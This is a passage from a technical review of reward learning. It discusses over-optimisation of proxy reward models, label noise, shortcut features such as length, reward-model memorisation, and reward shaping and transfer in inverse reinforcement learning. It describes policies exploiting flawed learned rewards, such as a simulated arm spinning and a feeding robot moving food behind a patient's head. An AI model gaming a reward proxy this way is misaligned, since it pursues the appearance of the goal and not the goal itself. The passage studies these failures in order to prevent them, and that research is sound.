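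These percentages probably exaggerate the role of noise. If noise lowers the gain from a single proxy, the same absolute improvement becomes a larger percentage. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than the single proxy's. In best-of-n selection, the version that penalised disagreement scored higher 57.2% of the time with exact labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. In PPO, the figures were 60.2% and 63.0%. By this measure, most of the benefit remained without noise.

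The five proxies disagreed even though they all learned from the same labels, unlike the networks in Christiano and colleagues' ensemble, which each had their own sample. The proxies differed only in the random initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Exact labels left enough undetermined for these differences to cause disagreement. Of the five proxies trained on exact labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. This counts against the hypothesis that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, for which Gao and colleagues had found weak support.

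Using the same labels also limits how much averaging can reduce the effect of noise, because a wrong label skews all five proxies. This may be why the plain average over-optimised in best-of-n selection with noisy labels but not with exact ones. The two more cautious methods avoided over-optimisation in both cases.

During PPO, Coste and colleagues measured how much the proxies disagreed about the policy's outputs. With exact labels, disagreement started low but almost tripled when the policy maximised the average score. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. Penalising disagreement kept the growth to about 20% in the noisy case. The disagreement penalty did not fully prevent over-optimisation on its own, but it did when combined with a small KL penalty weighted at 0.01. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a KL weight of 0.2, which noticeably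 reduced the gold reward.

### How much of the problem is noise?

No single figure separates the two causes. Gao and colleagues' curves show that the gold reward can fall even when every label is exact. The growing disagreement among Coste and colleagues' proxies suggests why: the policy moves towards outputs that the labels give little information about. Noise makes the problem worse from the start. Coste and colleagues could run best-of-n selection only up to about 8.4 nats, and over-optimisation was difficult to observe there with exact labels, so they used noisy labels to make it visible.

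Label noise explains part of the damage but not the basic problem. Some of the rest is due to chance in which pairs the labeller saw. But the capacity bounds do not cover a trained policy's outputs, and using fewer parameters, the usual remedy, did not help.

The Bayesian explanation fits the ensemble results better. An ensemble gives a rough sample of the reward models that fit the same set of exact labels. Where these models disagree about an output's score, the labels do not determine that score, so it makes sense to trust it less. This supports caution about unfamiliar outputs, but it does not show that the simplest of these models is correct.

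The convergence explanation does not imply any particular height for these curves. Fresh evidence, which every convergent method needs, should still help. Gao and colleagues calculated how much, but did not test the prediction. If a developer divides reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each, their formula implies that the final gold reward will be higher by βd ln k, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. With β = 0.1, d = 10 and four stages, the improvement would be about 1.4.

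The simulated setting also favours large models, because the gold labellers are themselves large neural networks whose preferences may be too complicated for a small proxy to represent. In Gao and colleagues' study, the proxies had the same architecture as the gold model. A labeller whose preferences depend on only three features might give a different result. Researchers could test this by training models of several capacities from scratch on such a labeller's preferences, using the same pairs with and without noise, and then optimising policies against each model.

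Gao and colleagues point out that their gold reward is correct by definition, so their experiments cannot detect over-optimisation caused by a difference between what the labeller marks as better and what people actually want.

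## Exact preferences that teach the wrong feature

A reward model can agree with almost every exact label and still base its scores on the wrong feature. This happens when a shortcut feature appears alongside what the labeller cares about throughout the training pairs, so that either would explain her choices. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this mistake reward confusion and relates it to a known failure in CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always to the right and agents can learn to run right instead of collecting it. Those agents train on the true reward, whereas a confused reward model misleads every policy trained on it.

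### Robots trained on a confused reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem with simulated robots. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get varied behaviour, they took a well-trained policy and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They labelled every pair of recorded attempts using the task's true reward. Since they added randomness only to the behaviour, their main results come from exact feedback.

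Their largest training set had 52,326 pairs from 324 attempts. They tested each reward model on pairs from 60 other attempts. They also trained a policy on the model's scores and, for comparison, another policy on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy's success, learned reward | Policy's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
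| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning was not to blame. In all three tasks, the reward model scored its own failing policy above the successful one.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the arm's angles and speeds as inputs, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. Speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the model gave it a small positive weight.

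Even a small weight on the wrong feature can lead a policy to learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose a reward model's score falls by 1 for each unit of distance and rises by 0.01 for each unit of speed. If the training attempts differ by up to 0.4 in distance and up to 5 in speed, speed changes the score by at most 0.05, and the model ranks most pairs correctly. But a policy that spins at a speed of 100 gains 1 point, which is more than it could gain by touching the target.

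Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy in Reacher but did not help in Feeding, where the model had misused a relevant feature. Most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute distance. The two agree in front of the face, and the signed version is the simpler function, a straight line instead of a V. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

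Fewer inputs are not always better. In a separate set of Feeding runs, hiding the food from the reward model cut the policy's success from 97% to 4%. In Itch Scratching, the true reward for scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and force, which the network never learned from its parts, even with exact labels and no distractors. Performance improved considerably when Tien and colleagues added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched, which gives the right rule a short description.

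### More data, larger models and noise

Increasing the training data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, success rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Success in Itch Scratching rose from 0% to 1.3%. Held-out accuracy rose in all three tasks, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen steady progress.

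Larger reward models did not reliably help. Only Feeding with the largest data set improved steadily with size, and with 780 pairs the larger models tended to do worse. One comparison used EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions on a chosen set of situations. A network with three layers of 256 units was slightly closer to the true reward than one with layers of 128 and 64 units on the reward models' training situations (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the situations that arose in policy training (0.707 against 0.598). This is some evidence that a smaller model can transfer better when the labels contain no noise, but it comes from a single pair of networks.

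The result was better on a fourth task, Half Cheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run. The true reward depends essentially on the animal's forward speed, which was a direct input to the reward model. With 7,140 or more pairs, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one, although policies trained on it still fell short. Tien and colleagues attribute the agreement to the simplicity of the true reward.

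They also tested noisy labellers. One chose with Bradley–Terry noise and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Held-out accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. Noise thus worsened a failure that also occurs with exact labels.

### Length, correctness and one revealing pair

Exact labels may not stop a learner from favouring the wrong rule. Suppose a labeller always prefers the correct answer, and in every training pair the correct answer is also the longer one. The rules "longer is better" and "correct is better" then fit the labels equally well. If the first takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 8, an Occam prior that gives a description of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ favours length by 2³, or 8 to 1.

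Both rules predict every training label, so the odds stay at 8 to 1 even after a million such pairs. When the learner compares a long wrong answer with a short correct one, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 8/9.

A pair like that is a counterexample to the length rule. If the labels are exact, one such pair is enough to eliminate the rule. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a label favouring the short correct answer has a probability of 0.8 under the correctness rule and 0.2 under the length rule, so it divides the odds of the length rule relative to the correctness rule by 4.

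| Counterexamples labelled in favour of the correct answer | Exact labels | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 for length | 8 to 1 for length |
| 1 | length eliminated | 2 to 1 for length |
| 2 | length eliminated | 2 to 1 for correctness |

With noise, the labeller may also get the counterexamples wrong. There is only a 64% chance that the labeller prefers the correct answer in both of the first two.

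Exact feedback therefore rules out the length rule only if someone asks about a pair that contradicts it. Suppose one pair in 1,000 is such a counterexample. A random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none, and the length rule will be 99.9% accurate on held-out pairs. But a policy trained to maximise length can produce long wrong answers, so counterexamples that are rare in the training data may be common in its outputs.

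A developer who suspects that a reward model has learned length can construct the revealing pair by hand. Otherwise, the usual method is to train several reward models and request labels for the pairs on which they disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. If three models each learned a rule independently at the odds above, there would be a 70% chance that all three learned length. They would then agree on the revealing pair, and the method would not select it.

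### When networks prefer the simple feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, had already warned that a bias towards simple features can harm transfer. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. In one of their data sets, each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict every label. Separating the two classes took one cut on the first feature, but four on each of the other 49, where the classes alternated in five bands.

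The trained networks used only the first of the 50 features. When Shah and colleagues shuffled its values among the examples, the networks did no better than chance, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. Similarly, when trained on images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, the networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, so they would fail wherever the digit no longer matched the vehicle.

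In another version, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could be at most 95% accurate, while a rule based on any one of the complex features could still reach 100%. The labels were all correct, yet the networks again relied on the simple feature, and this bias lowered their accuracy even on new examples from the same source. Training ensembles did not remove the bias.

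These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies relied on such data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give such a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that even when the training data has no obvious shortcut and its groups are balanced, the bias can worsen performance on the group whose examples are more complex for the model.

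This is consistent with the benefit that Mingard and colleagues measured when the target was simple. Here, the model can instead learn a simple function that matches the target only on the training data.

### Keeping the rule and memorising the exceptions

In the 95% case, a learner choosing only between the simple rule and a complex one would drop the simple rule at the first exception in exact feedback. But a flexible model can also keep the simple rule and store the exceptions separately.

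Suppose storing one exception takes 10 bits, enough to pick out one pair among 1,024. "Longer is better, except for this pair" then takes 15 bits. The correctness rule takes 8, so it is still much more probable. But correctness may be much harder for a network to represent than length. If it takes 30 bits, then after one exact counterexample the odds are still 2¹⁵, or about 33,000 to 1, in favour of length with an exception. After two counterexamples the odds are 32 to 1, and after three, correctness is the more probable rule.

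In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found signs of this in reward models for language. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of the same human comparisons, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. They measured how much the models memorised a pair by comparing the probability that models trained on it gave to its label with the probability that the other models gave. They then looked for features that predicted the difference.

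On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to give higher scores to longer, more complex answers and to answers that complied with the request. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models usually ranked the pair correctly only if they had trained on it, so training on these exceptions did not correct the general tendency.

The reward models also memorised facts about how researchers had collected the data. One data set contained answers from 21 chat models. The reward models learned to favour the style of particular chat models and memorised the pairs in which a usually preferred chat model lost. In the other data set, they memorised the preferences of less educated users. These users differed from the rest mainly in that almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, not in their English or choice of topics. A feature like this can raise accuracy on held-out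 pairs from the same collection but be useless elsewhere.

Most surprisingly, the models memorised easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one answer, more than difficult ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models lower the Bradley–Terry loss by widening the score gaps between answers they already rank correctly. For the data set with 21 chat models, the researchers included preference strength in the training loss, which may explain part of the effect, but the other data set showed the effect without this.

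The labels in this study came from people and were not exact, so some memorised exceptions may have been mistakes. The results are also correlations, and each estimate for unseen pairs comes from only five trained models. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Reward models that learn particular words

Which features are simple also depends on how a model computes its score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that can share the same language model, data and loss. Explicit models use the usual scoring layer. Implicit models, as in direct preference optimisation, use β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability after training and its probability before.

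They worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer. With the hidden states held fixed, an explicit model changes the score of answer c in proportion to

h(c) · (h(a) − h(b)),

where a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one and h is the hidden state. The score of c rises if its hidden state is more aligned with that of a than with that of b. Since hidden states largely reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a should benefit too.

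An implicit model, by contrast, may learn nothing about tokens that are absent from its training pairs. Suppose every answer is a single token and training adjusts only the final layer, which holds one vector U for each token in the vocabulary. A token's log-probability is U · h minus a normalising term, where h is now the hidden state for the prompt. Subtracting the log-probability of the rejected token b from that of the preferred token a cancels the normalising term and leaves (U_a − U_b) · h, so a training step changes only U_a and U_b. If "yes" is always the preferred token and "no" the rejected one, training leaves the vectors for "sure" and "never" unchanged. Their scores remain equal, so the model's accuracy on that pair is 50%, however good its hidden states are.

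With longer answers, accuracy can fall below 50%. The probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely in the same position. Training that raises one answer's score may therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues tested this with exact labels. The prompts asked whether a language model agreed with a statement, and in every pair, one of four handwritten agreeing answers was labelled better than one of four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of reward model learned these rankings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were about 2% accurate, meaning they almost always ranked the disagreeing answer higher.

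They then trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
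| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better on new wording, but the implicit models did better when both were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the second result.

They also proved that an implicit model can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones. This counters a popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit model has the harder task of learning both. To score correct answers above wrong ones by a margin δ, the model need not raise the probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a correct answer with a probability of one in a trillion would remain very unlikely.

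Experimental results matched the proof. The models had to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models were 99.3% accurate and explicit ones 98.0%, yet the implicit models produced no correct routes. Further tests ruled out two smaller differences as explanations: the implicit score's use of hidden states from partway through an answer, and its comparison with the starting policy.

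Parameter counts do not explain the results either. When the hidden states are fixed, an explicit model trains a single vector, while an implicit one trains a vector for every token. The explicit model is simpler by this measure and handled paraphrases better, but it did worse when the data shifted from chat to mathematics and code.

### Penalising known shortcuts

If the labels cannot separate a shortcut from the real preference, the developer can supply the missing information. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this with a method called PRISM. It measures features such as an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, which are computed with simple rules, and how much the answer flatters the user, which a language model rates.

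PRISM changes the Bradley–Terry loss in two ways. It asks for a slightly wider score gap when two answers have similar shortcut features, since the model must then find some other difference between them. It also adds a penalty,

λ × (sum of the squared correlations between the score and each shortcut feature),

calculated within each batch of training data. The weight λ rises to 0.1 during training and then falls to 0.06.

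In the length example, suppose correctness correlates at 0.6 with length across a batch. At λ = 0.1, a score based on length alone is penalised 0.1, and one based on correctness 0.036. If we treat the loss on each pair as a negative log-probability, the difference of 0.064 per pair overturns the 8-to-1 odds after 33 pairs, without any counterexample. The information favouring correctness comes from the developer's judgement that length should not count.

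The labeller is indifferent to length, but the true score still has a correlation of 0.6 with it, so a score with no correlation is wrong. If c is correctness and ℓ is length, both with a variance of 1, the score c + wℓ is uncorrelated with length only when w = −0.6, which marks down long answers. The weight on the correlation penalty is small, so the labels may prevent such an extreme result.

PRISM therefore does not make the reward model simpler in any of the usual senses. The network has as many parameters as before, and its score may need a longer description. The method replaces the network's bias with one the developer chose, which helps if the list of shortcuts is right. Ye and colleagues' list also includes helpfulness, which most labellers presumably care about.

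PRISM's gains are modest. On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with PRISM scored 87.8, against 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 87.0 for the text-loss method of Yang and colleagues. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style and to subtle errors, it scored 71.0, against 70.1 for the best of the other models. Ye and colleagues give no error bars, and the RM-Bench models had different training data.

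On RM-Bench, PRISM's score had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, whereas the ordinary model's score was strongly correlated with length. But PRISM was only 46.9% accurate on the hardest pairs, below several other models and the 50% expected from guessing, so something still skewed its scores on those pairs. However, policies trained or selected with PRISM won more often against GPT-4's answers than those using the other reward models tested.

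### What the three explanations predict

The Bayesian explanation predicts these failures if it uses the network's own prior. A learner with an Occam prior should prefer length to correctness when length is easier to represent and the labels fit both. But the explanation becomes circular if we call a feature simple only after seeing that a network learned it. Shah and colleagues avoided this by defining simplicity in advance. Razin and colleagues avoided it by using the way each model computes its score to derive that implicit models would struggle with new wording. A prior that judged simplicity by the length of a feature's English description would not have predicted either result, since "correct" is a short word.

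The usual explanation, overfitting to noise, does not predict these failures. The robot labels were exact, and the reward models did about as well on held-out pairs as on training pairs. Chance in the choice of pairs explains a shortcut that disappears with more data from the same source, and perhaps part of the improvement in Feeding, but it cannot explain a shortcut that the source creates, because every further sample contains it.

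Under the convergence explanation, length and correctness are equally simple because each is a single feature, so Kelly's theory gives no reason to start with either. According to the theory, a convergent learner that starts with the wrong feature will eventually correct the mistake, but only after it sees data that contradict its choice.

Real training also might not use the revealing data well. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten attempts from the current policy, labelled the new pairs exactly and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the policy still performed poorly, although the reward model remained very accurate on test pairs.

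## Rewards that depend only on the state, and why they carry over to new environments

A reward model can fail in a changed environment even if its training data contained no shortcut. Researchers have studied this failure most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learner assumes that the expert giving the demonstrations is competently pursuing some reward, and looks for one that would explain the expert's behaviour. A developer can then train a policy on that reward in environments where copying the expert's movements would no longer work.

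However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any optimal expert. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations depended on the learner not knowing the person's planner (how the person turns rewards into actions), but some ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the planner exactly.

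### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to alter a reward without altering the best policy. Take any function φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

γφ(next state) − φ(state)

to the reward for every step. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. This change is called potential-based shaping. Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so only the potentials of the first and last states affect the total. If all attempts start in the same state and end with zero potential, every total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

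Suppose an agent starts in state A. Going left leads to B, going right leads to C, and the attempt ends one step later. The true reward is 1 for C, which the agent collects as it leaves, and 0 for everything else. There is no discounting. Let φ(C) = 5, with zero potential elsewhere. Going right from A earns 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, and leaving C earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. The total is still 1 for going right and 0 for going left, so the agent still goes right.

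Suppose a reward model has stored these numbers by state and action: 5 for "right" in A and −4 for leaving C. In a new environment with the two paths swapped, right leads to B and left leads to C. Going right earns 5 and going left earns −4, so the agent goes right, to B. With a state-only reward of 1 for C, the agent would go left, to C.

The model fails because it stored a consequence of the old layout as a property of the action. If it had attached the bonus of 5 to arriving in C, the bonus would have moved with C and the agent would still have chosen correctly, so the shaping formula alone does not cause the failure.

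Reward models fitted to comparisons can have the same problem. If a labeller compares only complete attempts from A, shaping never changes which attempt has the higher total, so even unlimited exact labels cannot reveal it. Comparing shorter clips can help, because shaping can change which clip ranks higher. Leaving C is truly worth 1 and going right from A is worth 0, but the shaped reward gives them −4 and 5. Skalse and colleagues characterise each source of data by the changes to the reward that leave the data the same, and each use of a reward by the changes that do not affect it. Comparisons of complete attempts are therefore enough for training a policy in the original layout, but not in the swapped one.

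### Separating the reward from the shaping

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, a method designed to keep shaping out of the learned reward. AIRL assumes an expert who usually takes the best action. The expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which is roughly the total reward the expert can expect after taking it. In the example, the expert goes right 73% of the time, as often as a labeller with Bradley–Terry noise would choose an answer that scores 1 point higher.

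During training, a policy tries to imitate the expert while a classifier tries to tell their steps apart. The classifier's probability that an action a in state s came from the expert is

exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking that action and f is a learned function. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than answer one half every time, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's probability. If f can be any function of the state and action, it makes a poor reward for other environments. In the example, f is −0.31 for going right, −1.31 for going left and 0 for leaving B or C. It rewards the expert's habit of going right and gives C no value at all, so it also fails when the paths are swapped.

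AIRL therefore splits f into

f = g(state) + γh(next state) − h(state).

The developer keeps g as the reward and discards h. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that h absorbs the part of the value that depends on the environment's dynamics. In the example, g is 1 for C and 0 elsewhere, while h is 1.31 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Going right still gets −0.31 (0 + 1 − 1.31), but the information about the layout is now in h, which is discarded. This works only if g cannot depend on the action, because otherwise g could absorb the shaping again.

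### What the theorem assumes

Fu and colleagues prove that, if training reaches its optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant. They make three assumptions about the task:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.
- The environment is decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, links can form chains, and all the states must be linked.

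The proof relies on a state-only reward leaving little room for shaping. If two possible next states had different potentials, the shaping term would depend on the action, which a state-only reward does not allow. Linked states must therefore have the same potential. If all states are linked, the potential is constant and changes the reward only by a constant.

The left–right example is not decomposable, because no state leads to A. A state-only reward of 10 for A and 1 for C would explain the expert's behaviour equally well, since every attempt passes through A exactly once. This reward would still work after the swap, but an agent allowed to wait in A would stay there. Fu and colleagues note that if an agent can eventually get from every state to every other, the environment becomes decomposable when the agent can also stay where it is.

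Deterministic dynamics also matter. If both actions in A led to B or C with equal probability, B and C would still count as linked, but the expert's choice of action would not show which was better.

Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to transfer to all dynamics. This seems too strong, because shaping that depends on the next state leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Their proof considers rewards that depend on the action, and it holds for that case.

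### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to get round a wall to reach a goal in a maze, passing the wall on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and for the test the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. They learned each reward in the original environment, then used it to train a new policy in the changed one. The table shows the average true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

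| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copying a policy that imitated the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The action-based reward encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which was now blocked. Under the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl with its back legs, but it scored less than half as much as it did under the true reward.

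Fu and colleagues used a linear function for AIRL's reward term and do not mention a different one for either version, with or without actions. If both were linear, the number of layers cannot explain the difference between them. Removing actions from the reward was also not enough by itself. An older method that classified whole attempts instead of single steps did badly in both tasks with either kind of reward (around −41 in the maze), because it had not learned the original tasks well.

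Restricting the reward to the state lowered AIRL's scores when the environment stayed the same. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an action-based reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811.2. This may be partly because the task's standard reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. On three other tasks, the state-only version was only slightly worse.

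### Learning from more than one environment

Later theoretical work studied when demonstrations can identify a reward without this restriction. Cao and colleagues proved that if the expert acts with the kind of randomness AIRL assumes, then for any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both those values and the expert's policy. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy gives only 80 independent constraints on them, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so one value remains free for each of the 20 states.

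They also proved that a second set of demonstrations lets the learner recover the reward up to a constant, if the expert pursues the same reward with a different discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive test for this. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward.

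Suppose the learner has data from the left–right expert in both layouts, and the candidate rewards are action-based, with φ(C) = x and zero potential elsewhere. In the first layout, the total reward for going right is 1 higher than for going left, whatever x is. In the swapped layout, the total is 1 − x for going left and x for going right. The expert goes left 73% of the time there, which requires a difference of 1, so x must be zero. This rules out the harmful shaping without assuming that the reward doesn't depend on actions.

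Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much two environments differ using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The angles compare the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each environment. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward is undetectable in both. The larger the second-smallest angle, the lower the error when the learned reward is used in a new environment.

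*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already shown that if the learner can choose any environments in which to observe the expert, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Each doubling of the states therefore adds about the same number of environments.

### Deterministic dynamics and exact feedback

An environment can have deterministic dynamics even if the labeller or expert doesn't give exact feedback, and vice versa. A language model that adds a given word to a text always gets the same longer text, but people may disagree about whether it is better. A robot on a slippery floor may end up in different places after the same movement, even if a program labels every result exactly.

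The identification theorems assume an expert whose choices are random in a known way, which is almost the opposite of exact feedback. They need this randomness because exact choices, like exact labels, do not show how large the differences in value are. In the two-layout example, an expert who always takes the best action goes right in the first layout and left in the second. This rules out x = 5, but any x below 0.5 still fits. Cao and colleagues say that very little can be inferred about the reward from such an expert. Demonstrations from an exact expert in varied environments can therefore still rule out harmful rewards, but they may not determine the true one.

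### Criticism and repair

Several researchers reported that AIRL's rewards transferred badly in their tests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the algorithm that trains the policy. Some of these researchers had replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic, which also rewards a policy for varying its actions. According to the paper, the switch improves imitation but adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the expert's policy in the source environment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend learning the reward with PPO and using soft actor-critic only to train the policy in the new environment.

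Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also replace decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy. The rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, must be one less than the number of states. They argue that large environments almost always meet this condition, so AIRL's design is not what limits transfer. But the condition cannot be sufficient, because rank does not measure whether the expert had informative choices to make. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and never has a choice. P − I then has rank 1, as required, yet every possible reward for the two rooms fits the robot's behaviour.

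Fu and colleagues noticed a form of overfitting in which the learned reward tends to fit the current policy's behaviour and lose the signal it gave earlier policies. This makes it hard to train a new policy on the reward from scratch. They reduced the problem by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) replaced the contest between policy and classifier, which often makes training unstable, with updates guaranteed to steadily improve the fit to the demonstrations. They report reward recovery that matches or exceeds the best earlier methods. However, a better fit cannot by itself remove shaping, because shaped rewards fit the demonstrations from one environment equally well.

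Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this ambiguity by choosing where the expert should demonstrate the task. They prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce it.

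They tested this on small random environments with rewards that could depend on actions. Every method received 100 demonstrations. The table shows the largest loss of value, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 environments the learner had not seen. In the first results column, all ten training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the second, some were much more alike than others.

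| Training | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, learned reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copied behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Ten environments, most informative first | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With one training environment, the learned reward transferred worse than copying the expert's behaviour. Varying the environment helped greatly in the first case, while choosing it carefully mattered more in the second. In a separate test with mazes, the method often chose unsolvable ones. When an expert who cannot reach any goal moves at random, the learner can infer that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. These results come from small environments and an expert with a known degree of randomness, and Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

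Transfer is harder when the goal changes as well as the dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (2026) learns separate representations of an environment's dynamics and its goals. On four simulated bodies, it and an earlier method, TraIRL, both reached at least 96% of the expert's score when only the dynamics changed. When the goals changed too, TraIRL fell to 50–57%, while *ConTraIRL* stayed at 93–97%.

### When the true reward depends on actions

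The state-only restriction helps by removing the ambiguity that prevented transfer in the left–right example, where the expert's behaviour was consistent with valuing either C or going right. But it does this by assuming that the expert values C. Suppose instead that the expert is indifferent between B and C, but turning left strains a worn joint and carries a penalty of 1. The expert again goes right 73% of the time, and a state-only reward of 1 for C again fits perfectly. After the swap, the state-only reward would lead the agent left while this expert would still go right, so the action-based reward is the one that transfers.

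No number of demonstrations in the first layout can distinguish the two experts. In the swapped layout, one goes left 73% of the time and the other goes right 73% of the time, so demonstrations there would reveal which reward is correct.

The overfitting explanation does not predict the benefit of a state-only reward. The harmful reward fits the expert's true policy rather than accidents of the sample, so unlimited data from the same environment would not correct it. A capacity bound would be tighter for the state-only class because it has fewer parameters, but the bound does not apply to a changed environment.

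The Bayesian explanation can predict the benefit if the prior favours rewards that depend only on the state. A general preference for short descriptions isn't enough, because "go right" is as short as "reach C". In richer environments, the data can also support the restriction. With 20 states and 5 actions, a state-only reward has 20 adjustable numbers and the expert's policy has 80, so only a small share of possible policies could come from such a reward. If the expert's policy is one of them, the marginal likelihood is much higher for the state-only class. The left–right example provides no such evidence, because its policy is a single number that either class can match.

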